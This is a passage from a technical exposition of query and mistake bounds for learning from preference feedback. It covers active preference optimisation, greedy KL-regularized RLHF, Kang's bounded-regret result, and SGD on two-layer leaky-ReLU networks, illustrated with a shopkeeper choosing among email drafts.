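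Averaging takes many answers when two drafts have similar rewards. If their true rewards differ by 0.1, the shopkeeper picks the better one 52.5% of the time. A program that repeated the question would need about 1,080 independent answers for the majority to have a 95% chance of being right. For a difference of 0.05, it would need about 4,330. Halving the difference quadruples the number of answers, so a bound for noisy comparisons has to grow at least as 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference in reward.

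### When the program asks

Ji and colleagues propose an algorithm called active proximal policy optimization (APPO). The true reward is w*·φ(x, y), where w* has length at most B and each difference vector has length at most L. The learner knows the link function, which converts a difference in reward into a preference probability (the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model). The reward gap Δ is positive.

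The program keeps a matrix that records which pairs it has asked about:

Σ = λI + the sum of zzᵀ over all queried pairs, with λ = 1/B².

The uncertainty of a difference vector z is then

u(z) = √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z).

Suppose the features are friendliness and precision and B = 1. Before any query, the uncertainty of z is its length. After 99 queries about pairs with difference vector (1, 0), the uncertainty of that vector has fallen from 1 to 0.1, whatever the shopkeeper answered, while that of (0, 1) is still 1. A pair that differs in both features, with difference vector (0.6, 0.8), has an uncertainty of 0.80.

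For each email, the program estimates the weights by maximum likelihood from the answers so far and picks one draft at random as a reference. It calculates each draft's optimistic lead over the reference, which is the estimated lead plus β·u(z) for some constant β, and puts the draft with the largest optimistic lead on top. If the uncertainty of the pair formed by the top draft and the reference is at most a threshold Γ, the program moves on without asking a question or updating anything. Otherwise it asks the shopkeeper which of the two she prefers, adds the pair to Σ and re-estimates the weights.

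The published algorithm differs in one step. Before asking, it redraws the top draft from a probability distribution that it adjusts after each query. This leaves a gap in the proof, which relies on every queried pair having an uncertainty above Γ, because the redrawn pair may have less. Asking about the tested pair instead closes the gap and shortens the proof. It also removes the need for Ji and colleagues' assumption that the emails are independent draws from one source. The argument below is for this version, which has bounds of the same order.

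### Why the queries run out

The limit on queries comes from the elliptical potential argument, a standard tool in the theory of learning from partial feedback. The argument tracks the determinant of Σ, the product of its eigenvalues. The determinant starts at λ^d, where d is the number of features.

A query about z multiplies the determinant by 1 + u(z)². The program makes a query only when u(z) is above Γ, so each query multiplies the determinant by more than 1 + Γ².

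The determinant also has a ceiling. Each query adds |z|², which is at most L², to the sum of the eigenvalues. For a given sum, the product of d eigenvalues is largest when they are all equal, so after n queries the determinant is at most (λ + nL²/d)^d. Dividing by the starting value gives

(1 + Γ²)^n ≤ (1 + nL²B²/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially with n and the right side only as a power of n, so the inequality must fail once n is large enough. For Γ up to 1, Ji and colleagues derive

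n ≤ (16d/Γ²)·log(3LB/Γ).

With d = 10, L = 2, B = 1 and Γ = 0.1, this formula allows about 65,500 queries. Solving the inequality directly gives about 8,100.

The plausible weights form roughly an ellipsoid whose volume shrinks as the determinant grows. Amin and colleagues also used a shrinking ellipsoid, but theirs discarded half of the candidates after each correction. Here each answer is only added to an average, so later answers can outweigh a wrong one. Noise also can't push the number of queries past the limit, because the argument for that limit depends only on the pairs, not the answers.

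### Why the other rounds have no regret

Noise affects the accuracy of the estimate, but if β is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated lead in any pair is within β·u(z) of the true lead at all times. The required β grows as √d/κ, up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the smallest slope of the link function.

When this holds, the best draft's optimistic lead over the reference is at least its true lead. The program put another draft on top only if that draft's optimistic lead was at least as large. The top draft's optimistic lead exceeds its true lead by at most 2β·u(z), where z is the difference vector between the top draft and the reference, so the top draft falls short of the best one by at most 2β·u(z).

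In a round without a query, u(z) is at most Γ. If 2βΓ < Δ, the top draft's shortfall is less than Δ. Every draft that isn't the best falls short by at least Δ, so the top draft must be the best one, and the round adds no regret.

Every mistake therefore happens in a round with a query, so the limit on queries also bounds the number of mistakes measured against the true reward. This bound holds with probability 1 − δ, however many emails arrive.

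To satisfy 2βΓ < Δ, the program needs a threshold proportional to κΔ/√d, up to logarithms. Substituting this into the limit on queries, and adding up the shortfalls 2β·u(z) over the queried rounds, gives

queries = Õ(d²/Δ²) and regret = Õ(d²/Δ).

For d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, the leading terms are 10,000 queries and a regret of 1,000.

(One lemma in the published proof has d where the threshold should have √d, which would make the query bound grow as d³. The theorem itself has √d.)

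### What the notation hides

Õ omits constant factors and logarithms of d, 1/Δ, L, B and 1/δ, but no logarithm of the number of rounds. For the published algorithm, the regret bound also contains the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. In these two bounds, Õ also omits a factor of 1/κ², which can be very large. The logistic function is steepest at a tie, where its slope is 0.25, and flattens as one draft becomes clearly better.

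| Largest difference in reward | Chance that the person prefers the better draft | Smallest slope κ | 1/κ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 26 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 91 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 22,600 |

A person with some very strong preferences therefore makes the bound worse. When she strongly prefers one option, she almost always chooses it, so her answers contain little information about the size of the reward difference. The proof treats every answer as if it were this uninformative.

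For d = 10, Δ = 0.1, L = 2, B = 1 and 95% confidence, the constants in the published proof (with √d in the threshold) give a limit of about 190 trillion queries. Solving the inequalities directly, with the tighter noise constant that applies to yes-or-no answers, lowers the limit to about 440 million. The leading term of 10,000 shows how the bound grows but doesn't estimate how many questions the shopkeeper would face.

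This bound also depends on the number of features, unlike the perceptron's. With 4,096 activations from a frozen language model as features and Δ = 0.1, its leading term alone is about 1.7 billion.

The program also needs Δ to set its threshold. If Δ is unknown, Ji and colleagues suggest trying a range of values. If the value is too large, the program may stop asking while it still makes mistakes, and it then gets no further corrections. A value that is too small leads to unnecessary questions. With a threshold of zero, the program asks in all T rounds, and Ji and colleagues' bound on regret becomes Õ(d√T).

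APPO's estimator comes from *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Di, Jin and colleagues, 2023), which bounds regret but not the number of queries. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) gives an earlier algorithm that bounds both, and proves lower bounds on the tradeoff between them. According to Ji and colleagues, that algorithm's query bound is larger than APPO's by a factor of A³, where A is the number of possible outputs. With ten drafts, that factor is 1,000.

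### Wide intervals and close calls

APPO decides whether to ask about a pair by the width of the confidence interval for its lead, so it may ask even when the order is already clear, for instance when the estimated lead is 3 and the error is at most 1. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, show how many unnecessary questions this can lead to in a related problem, where the learner has a fixed list of pairs, chooses which one to ask about next, and must end up with the right order for every pair.

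Suppose there are ten pairs, each of which differs in one feature of its own. The difference in reward is 1 in nine of them and 0.1 in the tenth. A learner that always asks about the widest interval spreads its questions over all ten until it has resolved the hardest. With d pairs and a smallest difference of ε, this takes on the order of d/ε² queries, or 1,000 here. Zhao and Jun's rule subtracts the size of the estimated lead from the half-width of the interval and asks about the pair with the largest result. It soon drops the nine easy pairs and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² queries, or 110. (Both figures leave out logarithms and constants.)

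APPO can't adopt this rule as is, because its learner has to find the best of many drafts. A draft with a clear lead over a random reference may still be worse than a third draft.

Zhao and Jun also give a second algorithm whose query bound adapts to the difficulty of the list. Apart from logarithms and constants, the bound's leading term is at most 1/(8κ) times a lower bound that holds for any learner. That factor is about 1.2 if rewards differ by at most 2, and about 19 if they differ by at most 5. The full bound has other terms, including one for a warm-up phase that needs a lower limit on κ as input.

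### A margin on the noise

In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) use a learner that shows a person a single action in a single situation and asks whether the action is good or bad, instead of asking for a comparison. The true reward is 1 if the person would call the action good more than half of the time, and 0 otherwise. They assume something about the person instead of the rewards, namely that the probability of the person answering "good" always differs from 50% by more than a noise margin m. If an expert is right at least 80% of the time on every question, m is about 0.3.

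Under Bradley–Terry, a reward gap of 0.1 moves the preference probability only 0.025 away from 0.5. Assuming a reward gap also allows two bad drafts to be exactly tied, whereas assuming a noise margin on comparisons would rule out ties between any two drafts the learner might ask about.

The learner first explores its environment without feedback and collects a pool of situations and actions. It then picks its questions greedily, each time choosing the item on which the plausible models of the person's answers disagree most. As in APPO, this measure doesn't depend on the answers, so the learner can choose all its questions in advance and send them in one batch. If d is the complexity of the class of models, the disagreements on the first N chosen items add up to at most about d√N. The disagreement on any item never rises as the learner asks more questions, so after N questions the largest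 disagreement left in the pool is at most the average over the chosen items, about d/√N. After roughly d²/m² questions, the largest disagreement is below the noise margin m, and the learner can tell good actions from bad ones throughout the pool.

For a task of H steps, the total is Õ(H·d²/m²) queries. The complexity of the environment and the accuracy required of the final behaviour affect only how much the learner has to explore, not the number of queries. The result also covers some nonlinear models, for which d depends on the eluder dimension. This is roughly the length of the longest list of items in which no item's value can be determined from the values of the items before it.

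Kong and Yang tested the method in a simulated two-step task with 20 situations, five features and a noise margin of m = 0.05, and averaged the results over 100 trials. The learner needed about 70 queries to come within 0.02 of the best achievable reward and about 150 to come within 0.01. When it picked its questions at random, it needed about 200 to come within 0.02. The leading term of the bound is 20,000 for these values, but the bound is for the stricter goal of labeling every item in the pool correctly. The noise margin had a large effect, as the theory predicts. With 100 queries, the average shortfall was 0.05 for m = 0.02, 0.02 for m = 0.05 and 0.005 for m = 0.1.

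### Fewer labels for language models

Ji and colleagues adapted their idea to language models in an algorithm called ADPO. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a reply by how much more likely the model is to write it than before this training. ADPO requests a label when the scores of two replies differ by less than a threshold. Otherwise, it labels the higher-scoring reply as preferred and trains on that label.

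A 2024 experiment compared standard DPO with ADPO for fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters. ADPO averaged 59.01 on six benchmarks using about 32,000 labels, while standard DPO averaged 58.66 using about 62,000. The model had averaged 57.29 before either kind of training.

The higher average comes entirely from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where ADPO scored 45.52 and DPO 41.88. DPO averaged slightly higher on the other five benchmarks, at 62.0 against 61.7. With a lower threshold, ADPO used only 16,000 labels, but its score on school mathematics problems fell to 20.4, well below the model's 27.9 before training. Training on the model's own labels for confident pairs was important for the savings. Variants that skipped those pairs used 38,000 to 43,000 labels and averaged at most 58.50.

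Ji and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't cover ADPO. The reward isn't linear, and ADPO replaces u(z) with the difference between the two scores. That difference can be large even when the model is wrong, in which case ADPO trains on the wrong label. It can also be small because the replies are equally good, and ADPO then requests a label for a comparison that has no right answer.

An ensemble can distinguish uncertainty caused by too little data from a near tie between two replies. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) attach 100 small networks to one reward model and train each on the labels. For each prompt, a language model with 9 billion parameters generates 16 replies, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair on which the 100 predicted probabilities vary most. If all 100 are near 50%, the variance is small, so the algorithm is less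 likely to select that pair.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched standard training on 200,000. The labels came from a larger reward model that simulated a person with Bradley–Terry noise, so the experiment doesn't show that the saving would be as large with real people. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but only by extrapolating from fitted curves. Uncertainty explains only part of the tenfold gain, since updating the models during data collection beat standard training even without using uncertainty. The algorithm requests a label for every prompt and uses uncertainty only to choose which pair of responses to compare, so, unlike in APPO, the number of queries never levels off.

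Other recent work also reports savings. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) found faster convergence and higher test accuracy when the number of queries was tightly limited. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, matched or exceeded the results of fixed data sets with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. Two of their selection rules favour pairs in which one reply is predicted to be much better than the other, while Zhao and Jun's rule favours close calls. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that orders every pair correctly, whereas Melikidze and colleagues want data that improve a language model in fine-tuning. A clear contrast can be a good training example for that purpose even when its label is easy to predict.

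## Refitting the reward model after every comparison

APPO stops collecting comparisons for a pair once its estimate is certain enough. Language model developers often keep collecting comparisons and refit the reward model as the labels come in. A program that refits after every comparison changes its parameters in every round, so its number of updates has no finite bound. But the reply that the reward model ranks highest for a given email may stop changing, and we can ask how many rounds that takes.

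### Fit, tilt, sample

For each email, the program draws two drafts at random from its current policy, which gives every possible draft a probability. The shopkeeper picks the one she prefers. The program then fits the reward model by maximum likelihood to all comparisons so far and uses the fitted reward R̂ to compute its next policy:

new probability of draft y ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(η · R̂(x, y)).

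Here π₀ is the reference policy, usually the language model before any preference training. The number η controls how strongly the program tilts π₀ towards high rewards. Suppose π₀ gives three drafts equal probability and their estimated rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. With η = 1, the new probabilities are about 51%, 31% and 19%. With η = 5, they are about 92%, 7.5% and 0.6%.

Theorists call this loop greedy because it uses the estimated reward unchanged, whereas APPO adds a bonus for uncertainty. Usually, an unlucky early estimate can stop a greedy learner from ever trying a good option again. The tilt prevents this because, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a draft's probability never falls below e^(−η) times its probability under π₀, so the program keeps sampling every draft that π₀ can produce.

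### Logarithmic regret for the whole policy

The tilted policy maximises a combination of reward and closeness to π₀:

value of a policy = average reward − (1/η) · KL(policy ‖ π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. If the formula uses the true reward, the best policy is π₀ tilted by that reward. That policy is also random and gives worse drafts some probability.

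In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved that the greedy loop's total regret in this value grows only as log T. In their version, one of the two drafts comes from the tilted policy and the other from π₀. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had reached the same rate using optimistic estimates.

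The rate comes from how errors in the estimated reward affect the policy's value. If the three drafts have true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and the program estimates the middle one at 0.6, its policy with η = 1 loses 0.0011 in value. If it estimates 0.7, it loses 0.0045. Doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss, and in general the loss is at most η times an average squared error. After t comparisons, squared errors shrink roughly as 1/t, so the total loss is bounded, up to a constant, by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which grows as log T. Without the KL term, the loss can be proportional to the error, which shrinks only as 1/√t, and the sum then grows as √T.

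The full bound also contains the eluder dimension of the candidate rewards, which can itself grow with log T. It includes a factor of η·e^(2η) too, so raising η from 1 to 3 makes the bound about 160 times as large. Wu and colleagues don't know whether this factor is necessary. In their simulations with η = 1, the greedy learner's regret was only slightly higher than that of optimistic learners. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) analyses a greedy learner under a more general preference model and obtains regret that grows as (log T)².

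### Bounded regret for the top choice

In the example, both wrong estimates still rank the right draft first. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, therefore defines regret only by how far the reward model's top-ranked reply falls short of the truly best one, averaged over the emails that could arrive. He proves that the expected total regret stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are.

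Kang's result is about a program that collects feedback on random drafts but uses the top-ranked reply for the actual work. This regret doesn't cover the drafts that the shopkeeper sees. Even with a perfect reward model, a random draft in the example loses 0.34 on average compared with the best draft, so ordinary regret for the displayed drafts grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The theorem has these assumptions:

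- The shopkeeper's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and her true reward is in the class of candidates that the program fits.
- The class is compact. In particular, rewards are bounded, and for any desired accuracy a finite number of candidates can approximate all the others.
- Under every candidate in the class, the best reply to almost every email beats all other replies by at least the same gap Δ > 0.
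- The program finds the exact candidate with the highest likelihood.

The emails must also be independent draws from one unchanging source, so the theorem gives no protection against an adversary.

### The proof

Kang first shows that a fitted reward's wrong top choices, if it makes any, can't be arbitrarily rare. If two candidates differ by less than Δ/2 on every reply, they have the same top choice, because the best reply's lead is at least Δ and switching candidates shrinks it by less than Δ. Since finitely many candidates approximate all the others this closely, the class contains only finitely many different rules for choosing the top reply. Any two of these rules disagree on at least some minimum share of emails. A fitted reward's regret is therefore either zero or at least a positive amount ε₀, which is Δ times that share.

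A candidate with wrong top choices also predicts the shopkeeper's answers worse than the true reward does. The loss on a comparison is the negative log of the probability the candidate assigned to her answer. If the pairs come from π₀, the true reward has the lowest expected loss, and every candidate with wrong top choices has a strictly higher one. By compactness, a single g > 0, called the reference loss gap, is a lower bound on the difference for all such candidates.

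The program draws its pairs from tilted policies, however. If rewards lie between −B and B, tilting leaves every draft with at least e^(−2ηB) times its probability under π₀, and every pair with at least e^(−4ηB) times its probability. On the program's own pairs, a wrong candidate's expected loss is therefore still higher by at least

G = g · e^(−4ηB).

After enough comparisons, every candidate's average loss is close to its expected value. Once all of them are within less than G/2, the true reward fits the data better than any candidate with wrong top choices, so exact fitting can't select one of those. Kang shows that after t comparisons the chance of a wrong selection is at most 2N·e^(−ct), where

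c = G² / (128 · (log 2 + 2B)²).

N is the covering number, the number of candidates needed to come within G/32 of every other candidate. Adding these chances over all rounds, and counting any chance above 1 as 1, gives a finite total:

S = 1 + ⌈log(2N)/c⌉ + 1/(e^c − 1).

The theorem's limit on regret is D·S, where D is the largest possible loss from a single reply.

A round is imperfect if the reward model's top choice is wrong for some share of the emails that could arrive. The proof limits the expected number of imperfect rounds to at most S, because S already adds up the chances of an imperfect round. The regret bound gives a looser limit of D·S/ε₀, because each imperfect round adds at least ε₀ to regret. If D = 2, Δ = 0.2 and every wrong rule errs on at least 1% of emails, then ε₀ = 0.002 and this looser limit is 1,000·S.

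### 280 million rounds

With rewards between −1 and 1, η = 1 and a reference loss gap of g = 0.1, G is about 0.0018 and 1/c is about 277 million. This gap is fairly large, about the extra loss a candidate incurs by predicting 50% when the true chance is 73%. The bound S is roughly 1/c times log(2N) + 1, so each unit of log(2N) adds about 280 million rounds.

For a list of 1,001 candidates, S is about 2.4 billion. With noise-free labels, the halving algorithm makes at most nine mistakes on a list of that length. For a class with 25 parameters, a standard estimate of the covering number gives a limit of about 73 billion.

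Most of this comes from the tilt, because c contains the square of e^(−4ηB):

| Tilt η | Rounds per unit of log(2N) |
|---|---|
| 0 (all drafts come from π₀) | 93,000 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 million |
| 1 | 277 million |
| 2 | 825 billion |

The row for η = 0 also gives Kang's guarantee for a fixed set of comparisons collected in advance from π₀. The guarantee is about 3,000 times worse at η = 1, so his theorems don't explain why updating the policy during data collection would help.

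Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give a reason why drawing new comparisons from a partly trained policy can help. If π₀ rarely writes the kind of reply that people want, comparisons drawn from it contain little information about such replies. A partly trained policy writes more of them, so its next batch of comparisons is more informative. In a linear setting, Kim and colleagues prove that DPO's error shrinks by a constant factor with each new batch if the batches are large enough. Their algorithm fits only the newest batch, whose labels are noisy, so the error can't reach zero with batches of a fixed size.

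Rare replies can also enlarge Kang's bound by making g small. Suppose a wrong candidate misjudges only a reply that π₀ writes once in 1,000 times. Only about one comparison in 500 involves that reply, and with rewards between −1 and 1, each such comparison adds at most about 1.5 to the expected loss. The gap g is therefore at most about 0.003, and the bound is more than 1,000 times as large as with g = 0.1.

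For finite lists, much of the 280 million is an artefact of the proof. In an appendix on more general preferences, Kang compares each wrong candidate directly with the truth, using the square root of the ratio of their likelihoods. If the shopkeeper prefers a draft with probability p and the candidate predicts q, one comparison multiplies the expected value of this quantity by

√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)),

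which is about 0.97 for p = 73% and q = 50%. The same argument works for Bradley–Terry rewards. With g = 0.1 and η = 1, the quantity shrinks by at least 0.039% per round on average, so the chance that a given wrong candidate fits as well as the truth after t rounds is at most about e^(−0.00039t). For 1,001 candidates, this limits the expected number of imperfect rounds to roughly 20,000 instead of 2.4 billion.

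It also estimates when the imperfect rounds will end, which the mistake bounds against an adversary couldn't do. After about 46,000 comparisons, the chance of any further imperfect round is at most 5%. This is possible because the emails are drawn independently, so a wrong candidate is unlikely to go undetected through years of easy emails.

### A gap for every candidate

The assumption about the gap is much stronger than it looks, because it applies to every candidate, not just the true reward. Suppose the class contains all weights in some box, as is usual for linear reward models. We can move gradually from one candidate's weights to another's without leaving the box. The rewards then change gradually too, so the top choice for an email can change only by passing through a tie. The assumption forbids ties, so all candidates in the box must have the same top choice for each email, and the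 program has nothing to learn about the top choices.

The same reasoning applies to a neural network whose parameters can take any value in a bounded range. Kang proves that such linear and neural classes are compact under mild conditions, but compactness doesn't give them a gap. Kang's theorem is informative only for classes made of separate pieces, such as a finite list of clearly different rewards.

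Language models raise a further problem because a reply and the same reply with one comma removed are different outputs, and the shopkeeper may not care which one she gets. Kang interprets the gap as a meaningful difference between the candidate replies that π₀ can produce. A developer could make such a difference more likely by having the program choose from a short list of distinct drafts, but the two best drafts will still sometimes be about equally good.

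### Levelling off after 100 rounds

Kang also ran a simulation on the linear test problem from Wu and colleagues. Each input and each of the six possible actions is a list of five numbers, and the reward combines them through a 5 × 5 matrix, so the learner estimates 25 parameters, each between 0 and 1. Kang did 50 runs of 200 comparisons for each of η = 1, 2 and 3, and checked the learner's top choices on 4,096 inputs after every round.

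The top choice's regret fell to nearly zero well before round 100, and total regret levelled off after about 100 rounds. This happened for all three values of η, although the bound for η = 3 is almost nine million times the bound for η = 1 if the other quantities stay the same.

Kang acknowledges that the simulation doesn't test the theorem. The fitted class contains the matrix of zeros, which scores all six actions equally, so it violates the gap condition. The numerical optimiser also isn't guaranteed to find the exact best fit.

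The problem was also easier than a random one, because Kang's program tried random problems until it found one in which the best action always led the second best by at least 0.2. It accepted the 47th, where the smallest lead across 20,000 inputs was 0.2703. The average lead was 1.9, which corresponds to an 87% chance of preferring the best action to the second best.

Imperfect rounds may also continue after the regret curve looks flat. In a companion experiment, Kang fitted the same model to comparisons collected in advance and repeated this 200 times. Average regret was only around 0.0001 after 100 comparisons, and its decline looked more like an exponential curve than like 1/n. But it was still above zero at every sample size he checked from 100 to 1,000, so at each size at least one run had some wrong top choices.

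### One pass over the data

Refitting after every comparison takes a lot of computation. If each fit makes ten passes over the data, the program processes about 500 million comparisons over 10,000 rounds, nearly all of them old. In general, the total work grows as T² log T, and the program has to store every comparison.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, replace the refit with a single small step, so the program uses each comparison once and can then delete it. Their starting point is an earlier method that summarises all past losses by a quadratic function centred on the current weights wₜ. The new weights minimise

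loss on the newest comparison + (1/(2a)) · (w − wₜ)ᵀ H (w − wₜ),

where a is a step size. The matrix H adds up the curvature of the past losses, so the weights move least in the directions about which the earlier comparisons were most informative. This minimisation still has no closed-form solution and needs several iterations per round. Li and colleagues therefore approximate the newest loss as well, which gives a formula for the new weights. Their method is a form of online mirror descent, a family of algorithms that balance the newest loss against the distance from the current weights.

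The work and memory per round no longer grow with the number of comparisons. They still depend on the number of features d, because H has d² entries. With 4,096 language model activations as features, H has about 17 million entries.

For a program that learns while in use, Li and colleagues prove a regret bound of Õ(d·√(T/κ)), where κ is again the smallest slope of the logistic function (they use κ for its inverse). An earlier method, which needs more computation because it refits in every round, has a bound of Õ(d·√T/κ). If rewards differ by up to 5, 1/κ is about 150, so the new bound is lower by a factor of about 12, ignoring constants and logarithms.

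This regret compares the program's outputs with the best ones and includes no bonus for staying close to π₀. The bound holds without a gap, but it grows without limit, so it doesn't imply a finite number of mistakes. With d = 10, a million rounds and rewards that differ by at most 2, its leading term is about 31,000, or 0.03 per round.

Li and colleagues also applied their method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, using comparisons from the public UltraFeedback data set. They report that the results support the theory, both for training on collected comparisons and for learning during deployment. Like the perceptron's bound, the theory covers only a linear reward on fixed features, such as those from a frozen language model.

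## Gradient descent on a two-layer network

Novikoff's proof applies to fixed features, so it doesn't directly cover a network whose hidden layer also learns from the corrections. Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017) adapted the proof to one kind of two-layer network in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*. Their bound on the number of updates doesn't depend on the network's width.

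The network labels single inputs instead of comparing pairs. In the shopkeeper's case, the program would judge one draft at a time, and she would say whether it was acceptable. A draft has features x of length at most 1 and a label y, which is +1 if she accepts the draft and −1 if she doesn't. The data are linearly separable, so some weight vector w* satisfies y(w*·x) ≥ 1 for every draft. Scaling w* to length 1 gives a margin of γ = 1/|w*|.

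The network has k positive neurons with weights w₁, …, w_k and k negative neurons with weights u₁, …, u_k. Its output is

N(x) = v · (σ(w₁·x) + … + σ(w_k·x) − σ(u₁·x) − … − σ(u_k·x)).

The function σ is the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope α between 0 and 1. The plain ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns negative numbers into 0. Training changes the hidden weights but not v. Keeping v fixed limits the network little, because scaling a neuron's hidden weights has the same effect as scaling its contribution to the output.

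The learner runs stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, on the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·N(x)). It takes one draft at a time and moves the weights by a step of size η in the direction that reduces the loss. It therefore updates whenever y·N(x) is below 1, even if the label was right. If the weights start at zero and v = 1/√(2k), the number M of updates satisfies

M ≤ |w*|²/α² + 2|w*|²/(ηα²).

For |w*| = 10 and α = 0.1, the first term is 10,000, while the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes on the same data. The second term adds 20,000 for η = 1 and 2 million for η = 0.01. Random starting weights of length up to v add only about 2,650 for η = 1.

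The perceptron is the better choice for such data. Brutzkus and colleagues asked whether using a larger network than necessary would do any harm.

### The perceptron's proof, neuron by neuron

Let W be all the hidden weights joined into one long vector. The reference vector W* contains w* for each positive neuron and −w* for each negative one, so its length is √(2k)·|w*|.

An update on draft x adds ηv·s·y·x to the weights of each positive neuron and subtracts the same kind of term from those of each negative neuron. Here s is the slope of σ at the neuron's current input, which is 1 or α. Since y(w*·x) ≥ 1, every neuron moves towards its reference weights and adds at least ηvα to W·W*. After M updates,

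W·W* ≥ 2kηvαM.

The growth in length is limited because, for a leaky ReLU, the slope times the input equals the output. The cross term in |W|² is therefore 2η·y·N(x), which is less than 2η whenever the learner updates. The squared length of the step itself is at most 2kη²v², so

|W|² ≤ M(2η + 2kη²v²).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, W·W* is at most √(2k)·|w*|·|W|. Combining the three inequalities gives

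M ≤ (|w*|²/α²) · (1 + 1/(kηv²)).

With v = 1/√(2k), the product kv² is always 1/2, so the bound does not depend on the width. When α = 1, the network is linear, and the bound becomes the one for a perceptron that updates on narrow wins, with threshold β = 1/η.

The factor 1/α² in the first term is larger than necessary. The proof bounds progress as if every slope were α and step length as if every slope were 1, but both can't be true in the same update. If S is the sum of the slopes in one update, progress is at least ηvS and the squared length of the step is at most η²v²S. Keeping S in the calculation lowers the first term to |w*|²/α, or 1,000 in the example. If the learner starts from zero weights and updates only on mistakes and ties, the step-size term disappears and the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes.

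Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, obtained the same dependence on α and γ for a different algorithm, which computes the gradient over the whole data set and takes large steps that grow as the loss falls. After at most 1/(αγ²) steps, again 1,000, it can reach any desired training loss if the step-size setting is large enough. Each step uses all the examples, so the result doesn't bound the number of mistakes on drafts that arrive one at a time.

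### Updates that follow no mistake

Brutzkus and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order |w*|/η + |w*|² updates. They use d examples, each with a single feature of its own, and label them all positive. Then w* = (1, …, 1) and |w*|² = d. An update on one example doesn't affect the output for the others, so the learner must update on each example at least once. The term |w*|/η comes from starting weights that point the wrong way, which take many updates to reverse when the steps are small.

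Small steps require many updates on these examples, even from zero weights. One update raises the output for its example by at most η, so with η = 0.01 it takes at least 100 updates to raise it from 0 to 1. For 100 examples, the total is at least 10,000 updates. Only 100 of them follow a tie, where the output is 0, and the rest increase an output that is already positive.

### Threes and fives

In a 2017 experiment, Brutzkus and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten threes from fives. They used 4,000 linearly separable MNIST images of 784 pixels each, 3,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The networks had 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden neurons, and each result was an average over 40 runs. Networks of all three sizes reached zero training loss and classified the test images well.

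The network had enough capacity to overfit. By a theorem that the paper adapts from earlier work, eight hidden neurons can fit any labels on almost any 3,000 inputs of this size. But SGD didn't end up at one of the many parameter settings that fit the training images and fail on new ones.

The update bound M partly explains why the network does well on new examples. The final network depends only on its starting weights and the examples that caused updates, so if there are few of these, the remaining training examples work like a test set. With probability 1 − δ, the error on new examples is then at most (8M/n)·ln(n/δ), where n is the number of training examples. But for M = 30,000, guaranteeing an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes about 555 million examples, so the theorem is far too weak to explain good results from 3,000 images.

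### Why the plain ReLU gets stuck

As α approaches 0, the bound grows without limit. A plain ReLU neuron with a negative input is off, meaning it outputs 0 and SGD leaves its weights unchanged. If every neuron is off for some draft, the program can't score that draft above zero, and the shopkeeper's correction has no effect.

With a leaky ReLU this can't happen. Every example with a positive loss pulls the weights towards W*, so SGD can stop only where the loss is zero.

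For any finite set of separable examples, Brutzkus and colleagues construct weights that put a ReLU network at a local minimum, even though other weights would fit all the data. They choose a direction with at least half of the examples on its negative side and give every neuron a large component in that direction. They then add the separating vector w* to the positive neurons and subtract it from the negative ones. Every neuron is off for the examples on the negative side, so each of those examples has a loss of 1. The network labels the other examples correctly with zero loss. A small change to the weights switches no neuron on or off and doesn't reduce the loss.

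A ReLU network's starting weights can also prevent it from ever learning some examples. Suppose the d examples with one feature each are all labelled positive, and the starting weights are drawn at random, symmetrically around zero. Each positive neuron is off for a given example with probability 1/2. If all k positive neurons are off for it, the network can never learn that example, because training on the others doesn't change the relevant weights. With 1,000 examples and five positive neurons, about 31 examples are unlearnable on average. With ten, the chance that none is unlearnable is about 38%, and with twenty it is 99.9%. Extra width therefore helps a ReLU network avoid this problem, although it doesn't change the leaky network's bound.

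### Switching neurons on with noise

Wang, Giannakis and Chen (2019), in *Learning ReLU Networks on Linearly Separable Data*, add noise to the training rule so that the network doesn't stay stuck. When the learner decides which neurons to update, it adds random noise to their inputs, so a neuron that is off may get a correction as if it were on. The network's output and its loss contain no noise.

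Only neurons whose contribution to the output has the same sign as the label receive noise, so the squared length of the weights, |W|², still grows no faster than the original argument allows. If noise switches such a neuron on, its input was negative, so the extra cross term is negative too. If noise switches it off, the calculation loses a positive term.

Progress is slower, however. The leaky network moves every neuron in every update, but here the proof can count on only one. For H hidden neurons in total, zero starting weights and second-layer weights of size 1/√H, the bound becomes

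M ≤ H²·|w*|²·(1 + 2/η).

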